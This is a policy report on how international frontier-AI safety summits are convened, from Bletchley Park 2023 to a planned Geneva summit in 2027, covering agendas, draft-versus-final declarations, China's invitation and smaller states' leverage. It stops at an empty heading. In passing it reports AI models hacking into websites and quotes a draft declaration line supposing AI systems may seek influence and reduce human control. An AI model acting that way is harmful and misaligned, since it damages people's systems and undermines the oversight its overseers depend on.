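# How international summits on frontier AI safety are convened: agendas, preconditions, seats and the position of smaller states

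## How a summit is prepared and what can be settled before it opens

Governments have held a series of international summits on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, but their failure or misuse could harm any country. The United Kingdom convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in June 2027. In the second half of 2026, other governments and the United Nations (UN) held their own meetings and issued their own appeals, partly because AI models had hacked into websites.

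The series has no charter, permanent secretariat or membership rules. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, describes this as the reverse of the usual path. States normally found an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then convenes the summits, as with the yearly UN climate conferences. This gap remained in 2026, when the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said Switzerland hoped to establish stable processes for international dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026).

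### From the announcement to the final text

The host is the government or body that calls a summit, sends the invitations and writes the first draft. Its announcement settles a good deal. For Geneva, Switzerland made several decisions without needing any other government's approval. About a year ahead, it fixed the dates, the venue and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy and safe use. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the Swiss government then added a motto, a budget of about 6 million Swiss francs and a delegate to run the preparations, the physicist Fabiola Gianotti. According to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, it also decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to limit costs.

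The host then draws up the guest list. For Bletchley, the British government invited 27 states and the European Union to a day of talks among ministers. On the second day it held a leaders' session with a smaller group, which agreed an additional statement on safety testing. A state that signs the main declaration may therefore still be left out of other sessions.

The host circulates an agenda and a draft text, which officials called sherpas negotiate on their leaders' behalf before the summit. At the G20, the forum of the largest economies, sherpas oversee the negotiations, discuss agenda items and coordinate most of the work. They start "way ahead of the summit", the former Indian sherpa Suresh Prabhu told International Business Times for *G20 Sherpas*. Delegations send back changes and the host redrafts until few phrases remain in dispute. Leaders meet for a day or two, which is too short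 for drafting, and a well-prepared summit leaves them little to decide.

Sherpas do not always reach agreement before a summit opens. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *Multilateralism Is Dead. Long Live the G-7* that at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, they were still deadlocked at two in the morning after working for two days without a break, and decided to negotiate standing up to stay awake. The G20 did agree on a communiqué, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged that it did so only by fudging its differences on trade. Disagreements that remain on the opening day are rarely resolved at the summit. Instead, they lead to vaguer wording, a missing signature or a different kind of document.

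### What a summit can produce

The most demanding product is a negotiated outcome, a text whose wording the participating governments have agreed, such as the Bletchley Declaration. Any participant can hold up the text if the host insists that every government sign. If the host will accept missing signatures, a government that objects can withhold only its own, though the loss is serious when that government is the United States or China. None of the summit declarations so far is a treaty, and a signature commits a government politically at most. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation at New Delhi in 2026, said his country totally rejected global governance of AI, and that the United States still signed the summit declaration. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary and non-binding,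 which partly explains how the United States could do both within two days.

A host can also accept a weaker declaration to gain more signatories. India held its declaration back for a day after the summit closed while it sought more signatures. The Straits Times reported in *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* that the country's IT minister had already spoken of a "huge consensus" and more than 70 signatories, and had said the organisers were trying to maximise the number.

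A host's statement is a summary or appeal that the host or the chairs issue in their own name. Other participants need not approve it, so they cannot block it and are not bound by it. Hosts may issue one alongside an agreed declaration or when participants fail to agree on a text. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) accompanied a declaration and records a discussion whose main result the countries had already signed. At the 2018 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Port Moresby, the United States and China had fallen out over trade, and the chair published on its own authority a text that not all members had accepted. A reader who sees only the text can easily mistake this second kind of statement for an agreement.

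In an open call, a few sponsors write a text and then invite others to sign. Those who stay out cannot block it, and late signatories must accept the existing wording. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was launched in September 2026 with the signatures of 22 leaders and foreign ministers, representing twenty states and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch. By November the number of states had risen to 32, according to Head Topics, in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The call asks for mandatory testing of models before release and for governments to explore an international institution, but it creates no agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). An open call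 avoids vetoes, but the states whose consent matters most can ignore it without consequence.

Company pledges are promises by AI developers about their own conduct. At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to present at the next summit their plans for managing risk. A company can decline to join but cannot veto what its competitors promise. Governments cannot enforce such a pledge unless they write it into law. The Paris Call of November 2026 combines a company pledge with an open call, because governments and developers signed the same text. Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable for putting the call into practice and no sanctions.

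### Preconditions

Some of the hardest bargaining is over whether a party will take part at all. A precondition is something a party requires before it will call a summit, attend one or sign the resulting text. Four kinds are common.

Organisers can exclude a topic before a summit opens. The organisers of the UN's special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, left military uses of AI off the programme. Such an omission becomes a precondition when a government signals that it will not attend if the topic is included.

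A party may also demand or refuse a particular wording. Before the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, the US administration pressed for the word "reciprocal" in the passage on trade, and negotiators argued over whether to call the World Trade Organization's role "central", as Inside U.S. Trade reported in *Sources*. A single adjective can delay a communiqué because each side expects others to quote it in later disputes.

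A government may also set a condition about whether a particular guest is admitted or kept out. The design of a meeting can have the same effect without anyone making a demand. Velasco and colleagues warn that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), since it does not belong to the network. They see a similar problem with making the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) the secretariat, since China is not a member.

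Finally, a party may require certain states to reach an agreement first, usually the two major powers, the United States and China. A government may think a wider text is premature or worthless until those two agree.

All four forms favour states whose absence would damage the summit. If a major power stays away, the summit loses a government with authority over the companies concerned. Smaller states have far less leverage because they develop no frontier AI and cannot by themselves decide whether an agreement works. A host can usually invite another state instead, and a threat to stay away is effective only if many smaller states make it together.

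### Guest lists and the host's power

The host of a restricted meeting chooses its members, as at Bletchley and Seoul, which had the same invited participants. A universal meeting, such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open by right to every UN member state. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution 79/325, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to Swissinfo (*Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*). Unlike the summit series, the Dialogue has co-chairs and a joint secretariat, whose heads include those of the UN's telecommunication and cultural agencies (UN, *Setting the Scene*, transcript of the opening session).

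It is not unusual for a summit series to lack a secretariat. The German broadcaster DW, in *Behind the scenes*, likened the Group of Eight, now the G7, to a travelling circus without fixed administration or staff. But the G7 has fixed members, so whoever holds its presidency must invite the other six, who know years ahead that they will have a say. The host of an AI summit may change the subject and drop the previous year's guests, and a state left off the list has no body to appeal to.

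The same looseness also limits the host, which cannot compel anyone to come or to sign, or oblige its successor to follow up what it has started. Velasco and colleagues see advantages in the arrangement, because a host that can shape a summit to its own priorities tends to commit its head of government, and that prominence helps sherpas to extract promises. The drawback is that the main focus of the series has largely followed each host's national priorities.

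### Proposals for a more regular series

Velasco and colleagues break the design of the series into five elements: hosting, the secretariat, participant selection, agenda setting, and frequency. They weigh several options for each and make six recommendations, the last of which concerns other institutions.

On hosting, they compare a fixed rotation, competitive bids, rotation among regions and joint hosting. They prefer competitive bids combined with regional rotation, with the host chosen two years in advance. Bidding favours governments with the money and the will to host, rotation spreads the summits across regions, and early notice gives the host time to prepare. For the secretariat, they recommend a small core team that stays on between summits, with the host appointing the remaining staff. An office run entirely by the host loses records and experience, while a fully independent one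 needs funds and long negotiations, and governments may distrust the organisation that houses it.

They propose dividing participants into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with advanced AI, their term for roughly what others call frontier AI, and include leading AI countries and companies chosen by published criteria such as national capability or jurisdiction over developers. Track 2 would include a broader set of countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest. They argue that one set of participants cannot both reach decisions and confer legitimacy well, since the first takes a small group and the second a large one.

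The agenda would come from a multi-year roadmap. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, a committee of Track 1 members would set the Track 1 agenda, and the host would keep control of Track 2. This is meant to keep subjects from being dropped when the host changes. Summits would be held once a year, with a smaller technical and ministerial meeting in between, on the ground that six-monthly summits leave too little time for preparation and follow-up. About twelve months separated Paris from New Delhi, and sixteen will separate New Delhi from Geneva, which is longer than recommended. The sixth recommendation is regular contact with the UN, for legitimacy, and with the network of safety institutes, for technical knowledge.

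The scheme is coherent, but it would disadvantage smaller states. The memo's provisional list of sixteen Track 1 members includes no African or Latin American state, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all had seats at Bletchley. Since only Track 1 members could bid to host, a rotation among regions would skip Africa and Latin America until the list changed. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's authors, led the British government's work on Bletchley and was one of its two lead negotiators for Seoul. Two other authors work for Google DeepMind, the kind of company that would sit in Track 1. They know the process from inside, but their favourable verdict on the first two summits is partly a verdict on their own work. According to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation.

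People also disagree about what the summits should cover. Velasco's essay *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, argued that the series needed a niche, and that to find one it should give companies and civil society a real role, deal mainly with advanced AI, and tie its agenda closely to the work of the safety institutes. She reasoned that ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the OECD, the World Economic Forum and several UN events to choose from, and will skip a summit that offers nothing distinct. She saw the focus slipping already, from the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley, through innovation and inclusivity at Seoul, to five broad workstreams planned for Paris.

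Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, takes a different view. He told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. These wider risks are more pressing for a country that builds no frontier models, so a summit confined to Velasco's niche would give it little reason to attend. Her argument explains how to make a summit productive better than it explains why every country should attend.

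### The meetings from 2023 to 2027

We can compare these meetings by asking who called each one, who got a seat, what the parties had settled beforehand, and what smaller states obtained.

| Date | Place | Host | Kind of meeting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Restricted | Negotiated declaration; chair's summary |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea with the United Kingdom | Restricted | Joint statement; company pledges |
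| February 2025 | Paris | France | Restricted, long guest list | Statement without the United States |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | Restricted, long guest list | Non-binding declaration |
| 2026 | Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen | China and the United States | Talks between two governments | AI hotline |
| From 6 July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations | Universal | Exchange of national positions and practices |
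| 21 September 2026 | New York | Finland and Norway | Launch of a text | Open call |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris | France | Restricted, about 50 participants | Open call with company pledges |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown | United Nations and Barbados | Special summit, partly online | Hosts' statement |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland | Planned without a leaders' meeting | Partnerships, projects and roadmaps intended |

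## Bletchley Park 2023 and Seoul 2024: short guest lists and texts agreed in advance

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden at the White House. He named no venue and gave the date only as "this autumn". According to the UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he would use the visit to stress the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" working on an international framework. He had already consulted both groups in May, when the G7 discussed a shared approach at Hiroshima and he met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which his government called the three most advanced frontier AI labs. Two of the three executives, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, praised the plan in the announcement, about three months before formal talks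 with other states began.

The month and venue followed on 24 August, in Bletchley Park's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023). On 4 September the UK government published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action, a process for further international work, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint research, and a showcase of beneficial uses. In the same week Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's representatives, opened talks with other governments and some developers, so the agenda was already public when foreign governments entered the talks. The UK government described the process as consultative, but the chair's summary in November listed the same five objectives in the same words.

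In its introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government narrowed the subject to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems meant to be aligned with human values. The government thought existing international bodies and national policy could deal better with misinformation, bias and mass automation. It also set a limit of around 100 attendees to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came.

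### A declaration finished before the talks began

By mid-October the invited governments had a draft declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a version dated 16 October and a separate document that set 25 October, a week before the summit opened, as the target for the final wording. It cited a person familiar with the matter who said Sunak's administration was close to a final version. Several passages of the draft closely match the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the differences show what two weeks of bargaining changed.

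| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
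| Duty of developers | Strong responsibility for "potentially dangerous" capabilities | Strong responsibility for "potentially harmful" capabilities |

The host kept its main point, the reference to catastrophic harm. The negotiators removed every use of the word "dangerous" and the claim that an AI system might seek influence for itself. The draft called misuse and loss of control the most significant frontier risks, but the final text says only that "substantial risks may arise" from them. The names of the governments that asked for these changes are not public.

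The timing of the declaration's release shows that its wording was final before the discussions started. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the opening session on 1 November that the delegations had agreed on the declaration and that it "lays the foundations for today's discussions". The Independent's *‘World-first’ Bletchley declaration on AI safety agreed ahead of summit* (2023) reported her words at 11:51 that morning, when most of the programme was still to come. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) also presents the agreement as complete and the day's talks as yet to happen. Biden and several other leaders stayed away, but the delegations had already agreed on the text, so these absences could not lose it any signatories.

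Other results were also well advanced before the summit opened. The announcement of 1 November named the next two hosts, South Korea and France. Documents circulated with the October draft had proposed a report on the "state of the science", with experts nominated by the countries attending. Sunak put the idea to the public a week before the summit. On the second day, he announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that every country had committed to nominate experts and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had agreed to chair the report. Seven developers had published their safety policies on 27 October, after the government encouraged them to. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers later wrote that the summit would not have been as successful without the engagements of the preceding weeks.

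The declaration was bound to be general because 28 countries and the European Union all had to accept it before they met. It is fairly direct about risks and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It is much less specific about action. Governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they will build their own policies while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but the declaration does not oblige them to show a model to anyone. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the declaration with calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, which goes further than the declaration's wording.

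Some participants wanted to go further than the declaration, and the UK government recorded their ideas in its chair's summary. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that governments might treat some models as dangerous until developers had proved them safe, or test models during training as well as before release. One proposal would have required an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The declaration was already public, so these ideas could only go into the host's statement, as subjects for later summits. Keeping the declaration open to changes would probably not have helped much, since any government present could have refused to sign it.

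The discussion also went beyond the host's two kinds of risk, since it was easier to fix the declaration's subject in advance than to keep 150 people to it. Nick Clegg of Meta warned on the opening morning that speculative predictions might crowd out more immediate problems, and he had elections in mind. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, answered that the summit would discuss them that day.

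### The dispute over inviting China

Sunak's appeal to like-minded allies in June had not suggested that a Chinese delegation would attend. The question of Chinese attendance came up soon afterwards at a small expert workshop run by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). No government helped organise it, and participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed. Garfinkel and Heim drew on the discussion in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which lists six possible results of the summit, including joint statements by states, the beginnings of new institutions, promises from AI companies, and a commitment to meet every year. They thought such results could be worth more with China involved.

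Several participants argued that China had few other ways to join international talks on AI. The OECD, the G7 and meetings called by the United States would probably exclude it, while the UN would include it but might struggle to make progress. They also thought that global rules would fail without China, because careless development there could threaten every other state, and that export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay its most capable models. Finally, they argued that the timing was good, because Chinese AI policy was still taking shape and Beijing would be more likely to accept a framework it had helped to write. Fynn Heide, a participant who studied China's AI policy, argued that the summit could influence the country for the better. Several prominent Chinese academics had recently signed a public statement on the risks of AI, which suggested some interest in China.

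One attendee disagreed about inviting China, arguing that other governments and organisations might become less enthusiastic if it came, that the talks might produce more quarrels and fewer results, and that some subjects would be hard to discuss freely with Chinese officials in the room. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller side meetings could reduce these problems, which is close to what the British government then did. The claim that the opportunity was fleeting looks weaker now, because the United States and China began their own AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The point about venues was stronger, because no other meeting on frontier AI in 2023 brought ministers from Washington and Beijing together in a group small enough to negotiate a text.

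Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, objected to inviting China. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, citing the Japanese daily Nikkei, reported that Tokyo had told London it would not support an invitation. Huw Roberts, writing in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection from the London defence institute RUSI, also listed Japan among the opponents.

Sunak also faced opposition within his own party. The government confirmed China's invitation a week after news broke that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the decision in remarks reported by HuffPost UK, saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation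 in a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) attributed the invitation to Britain's wish to be a technology superpower as well as a leader in regulation, which the government recognised would require China's involvement in some respects.

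The compromise was to separate the sessions. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day and joined the declaration. On the second day Sunak chaired a meeting of what his government called "like-minded" representatives, and China was absent from the list of participants, the handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that the Chinese ministry later said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Dowden had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also mentioned rank as a possible reason, since Wu was junior to the other participants.

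The second day produced the more practical agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, sets out a plan for governments and developers to work together on testing. The parties were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, and ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies would support independent testing of their next models, and governments would build up the capacity to carry it out. China was not a party, and its ministry declined to say why, so it is unclear whether Beijing refused or the host never seriously offered it a place.

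Sunak treated China's signature on the declaration as a vindication. He told the summit that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that it could never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". But the declaration contains almost nothing that a government could break, which weakens Truss's objection and also means that China gave up little by signing. The signature did put China on record, alongside the United States, as recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that people might fail to control it. In his speech, Wu similarly called on countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China also joined the commitment to nominate experts for the science report. This is useful common ground for later talks, but it is little evidence of whether China would accept foreign testing of its models, because the host took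 up testing in a different group.

### The smaller states at Bletchley

The developing countries at Bletchley were Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Smaller, richer states such as Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates also had seats. Africa, which has 54 UN members, had three seats, and the Caribbean and Central America had none. Before the summit, the UK government spoke of inviting a small number of countries and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area". The host alone decided who met this loose test, which favoured governments with officials to spare for a new subject. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, when the wording was long settled.

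The eight invited developing countries obtained a passage in the declaration that welcomes policies to help them build AI capacity and close the development gap. They could also nominate experts to the panel advising on the science report. The chair's summary records the concern that countries with little access to the technology needed to build AI will still be affected by it. Although the declaration promised no money, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. None of the eight countries was in the group that agreed on testing the next day, which was the result with the most direct bearing on whether a dangerous model would reach their citizens.

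One contributor to the RUSI collection also objected that the guest list left out civil society. This overstated the absence, since the host had promised seats to civil society representatives and its summary says that some attended on both days. The host had also arranged four official events beforehand with two learned academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), a research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) and the trade association techUK, as well as question-and-answer sessions on social media. The objection was fair as regards influence, because trade unions and rights groups could contribute to the preparations but had no assured place at a summit of around 100 people and no part in approving the text.

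### Two levels of government at Seoul

The second summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, a little later than the six months planned. South Korea hosted it together with Britain, which gave Britain, the first summit's host, a role in setting this agenda too. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a leaders' session by video on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The South Korean foreign ministry held a separate event, the AI Global Forum, at the same time and place. According to CSIS, the hosts again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

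Each level issued its own text, and companies made a third set of promises. The leaders published their declaration on the day of their video session, so officials must have prepared it beforehand.

| Text | Signatories | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States; European Union | Not invited to the leaders' session; did not sign |
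| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | The ten countries above, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates; European Union | Attended; did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai |

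The eleven parties that had agreed on testing at Bletchley also issued the Seoul Declaration. What had looked like a single session for like-minded countries was now a separate upper level with its own declaration. The smaller group could also be more specific. At Bletchley, 28 countries had resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research", whereas the inner group at Seoul agreed to create or expand AI safety institutes and have them work together. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) quotes the accompanying Seoul Statement of Intent, which refers to a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence to inform policy efforts". Japan, South Korea and Canada announced institutes, following Britain and the United States. The governments still set no rules. The institutes were not regulators,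 and they needed common testing standards and an agreement on how much risk was too much.

Brookings found it significant that China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and suggested that Beijing might be reluctant to join arrangements it saw as centred on the West. But China was not invited to the leaders' session that produced the declaration, so the missing signature is weak evidence of what Beijing would have accepted. The ministerial statement is better evidence, because China attended that meeting and still did not join the statement. It may have objected to the wording, or to being asked to join at the lower of two levels. Either way, the Seoul texts lacked the backing of both major powers, which was the feature of Bletchley that Sunak had been proudest of.

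The smaller states were offered only the ministerial statement, and no African or Latin American country signed the Seoul agreement that had institutions behind it. Yoon had widened the agenda to innovation and inclusivity, which mattered more to many of the smaller states than testing frontier models. The two government texts set out principles such as "meaningful human oversight and effective data management and protection", and mention stronger social safety nets and protection for human rights. But Brookings noted that they contain little on next steps for innovation or inclusivity compared with their commitments on safety. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit unusual, and the Paris summit would widen the agenda further.

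### What the companies promised

The 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. Each framework would set the threshold at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and the companies promised not to deploy models that exceeded these thresholds. Earlier voluntary codes contained no such limits. Brookings judged the Seoul text less specific in other respects than those codes, which included commitments on watermarking AI-generated content and on reporting what a system can do. Each company also chose its own threshold, so two developers could keep the same promise while accepting quite different levels of risk.

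The list of companies extended beyond the countries in the governments' inner group, with G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Brookings assumed that Beijing had approved Zhipu's participation and interpreted it as a way to test what would happen if leading Chinese developers joined while the government held back. That is a guess about Beijing's motives, but such a test was possible because a company could sign the text without committing its government to anything.

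The large American signatories published their frameworks, most of them by the Paris summit in February 2025. The pledge was still voluntary in 2026, but by then California law required the largest developers to publish such a framework.

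## Paris 2025: a wider agenda and a text two governments refused

France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was named the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the new name marked a change of subject, because President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and its uses rather than concern about its risks.

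About three weeks before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues for GovAI, listed the programme's five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier model safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of the trust track. Anne Bouverot led the preparations for Macron, and each track had a working group. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired the governance group. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* records that the group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups.

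The guest list grew with the agenda. Bletchley had drawn about 150 people. France invited nearly 1,000 from about 90 countries, and more than 1,000 took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The organisers claimed in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* to have involved more than 700 people in the working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Civil society, which had little influence on the Bletchley text, was consulted on a large scale this time, but officials still negotiated the statement separately.

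### What GovAI wanted from Paris

Dennis and colleagues proposed judging the summit by whether it secured the future of the series, brought in senior figures from both the United States and China, and showed progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

They thought that, for the series to last, participants should agree on its scope, its timetable and an open method of choosing hosts, ideally two summits ahead. The Paris summit settled only the next host, India, which the French presidency announced as the summit closed (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The final statement contains no rules for the series, and its list of forthcoming AI meetings leaves out the Indian summit.

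China signed the Paris statement after signing neither government text at Seoul. Macron and President Xi Jinping had issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024 that confirmed China's participation, and Bouverot's team had visited Beijing that November. China's support for the safety work was less clear. Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on AI risks, but MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that one Chinese envoy disparaged the international safety report begun at Bletchley. The United States did not sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance, who represented it, gave a speech and left before Macron's closing address.

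The summit was weakest in following up on promises made at earlier summits. The companies at Seoul had promised to present their safety frameworks in Paris, so France had reason to make the presentations a priority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had to arrange them hastily in hotels around the city. The safety report was discussed in a back room. Companies and scientists did much of the promised work, but the host gave it no prominent place at the summit.

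### From draft to signature

The European Commission needed EU governments' approval before it could endorse the statement, and the paperwork from that process shows how early the text was fixed. The dates below come mainly from two Council of the European Union documents, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

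| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | EU governments authorise the Commission to negotiate |
| 14 January 2025 | The Commission discusses a first draft with them |
| 20 January | Donald Trump takes office in Washington |
| 21 and 31 January | The Commission discusses further drafts |
| 4 February | The Commission submits what it calls the final version |
| 6 February | All EU governments approve it |
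| 10–11 February | The summit meets and France publishes the statement |

In the week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, made public a draft of the statement dated 30 January. The published statement follows that draft almost word for word. The version that EU governments approved differed from both in one sentence. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants say that they "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published statement, they only take note of discussions in other forums. The mapping was the governance group's project, and Singh and Verdier reported on it in their own names. The change shows that small edits were still possible after the EU approved the text.

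The final text covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. They do not mention loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. An early draft seen by MLex included a promise of "clear monitoring" of progress on the commitments, but this was gone by 30 January. The final text also omits the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

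Press reports differ on how many governments signed. The official list, in the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) from the Élysée, the French president's office, has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. An earlier Élysée release, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had 73 numbered entries. It listed Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and mixed governments with bodies such as UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The figure of "60 countries" in some reports probably includes the two unions.

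China, France, India, Japan and Germany signed. Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list of signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The RUSI commentary describes several Bletchley countries besides Britain and the United States as having refused, but the list shows only that they did not sign.

### Washington's reasons

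Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that the United States gave no immediate explanation for not signing, so the best public evidence of its reasons is Vance's speech on 11 February. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: make American AI the global standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and pursue growth that benefits workers. Vance also attacked the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and objected to governments preventing adults from accessing opinions that officials consider misinformation. He warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China.

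Little of the speech is aimed at the statement, which regulates nothing and lists innovation among its priorities. But some of the statement's wording conflicts with the speech. A government that sees policing misinformation as censorship would be reluctant to promise to protect "information integrity", and one that wants American technology to dominate may dislike a call to avoid market concentration. Many people in Paris suspected that the language on diversity and inclusion was the obstacle to signing.

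According to the RUSI commentary, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, these were preconditions for signing, and France met only the first. Even then, existential risk was already absent from the draft of 30 January. The published text still includes an observatory on AI's energy use, a priority on making AI sustainable "for people and the planet", and several references to the UN. France had dropped most of the safety content, which the new US administration cared little about, but kept the passages on the environment and the UN that the administration reportedly would not sign.

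### London's reasons

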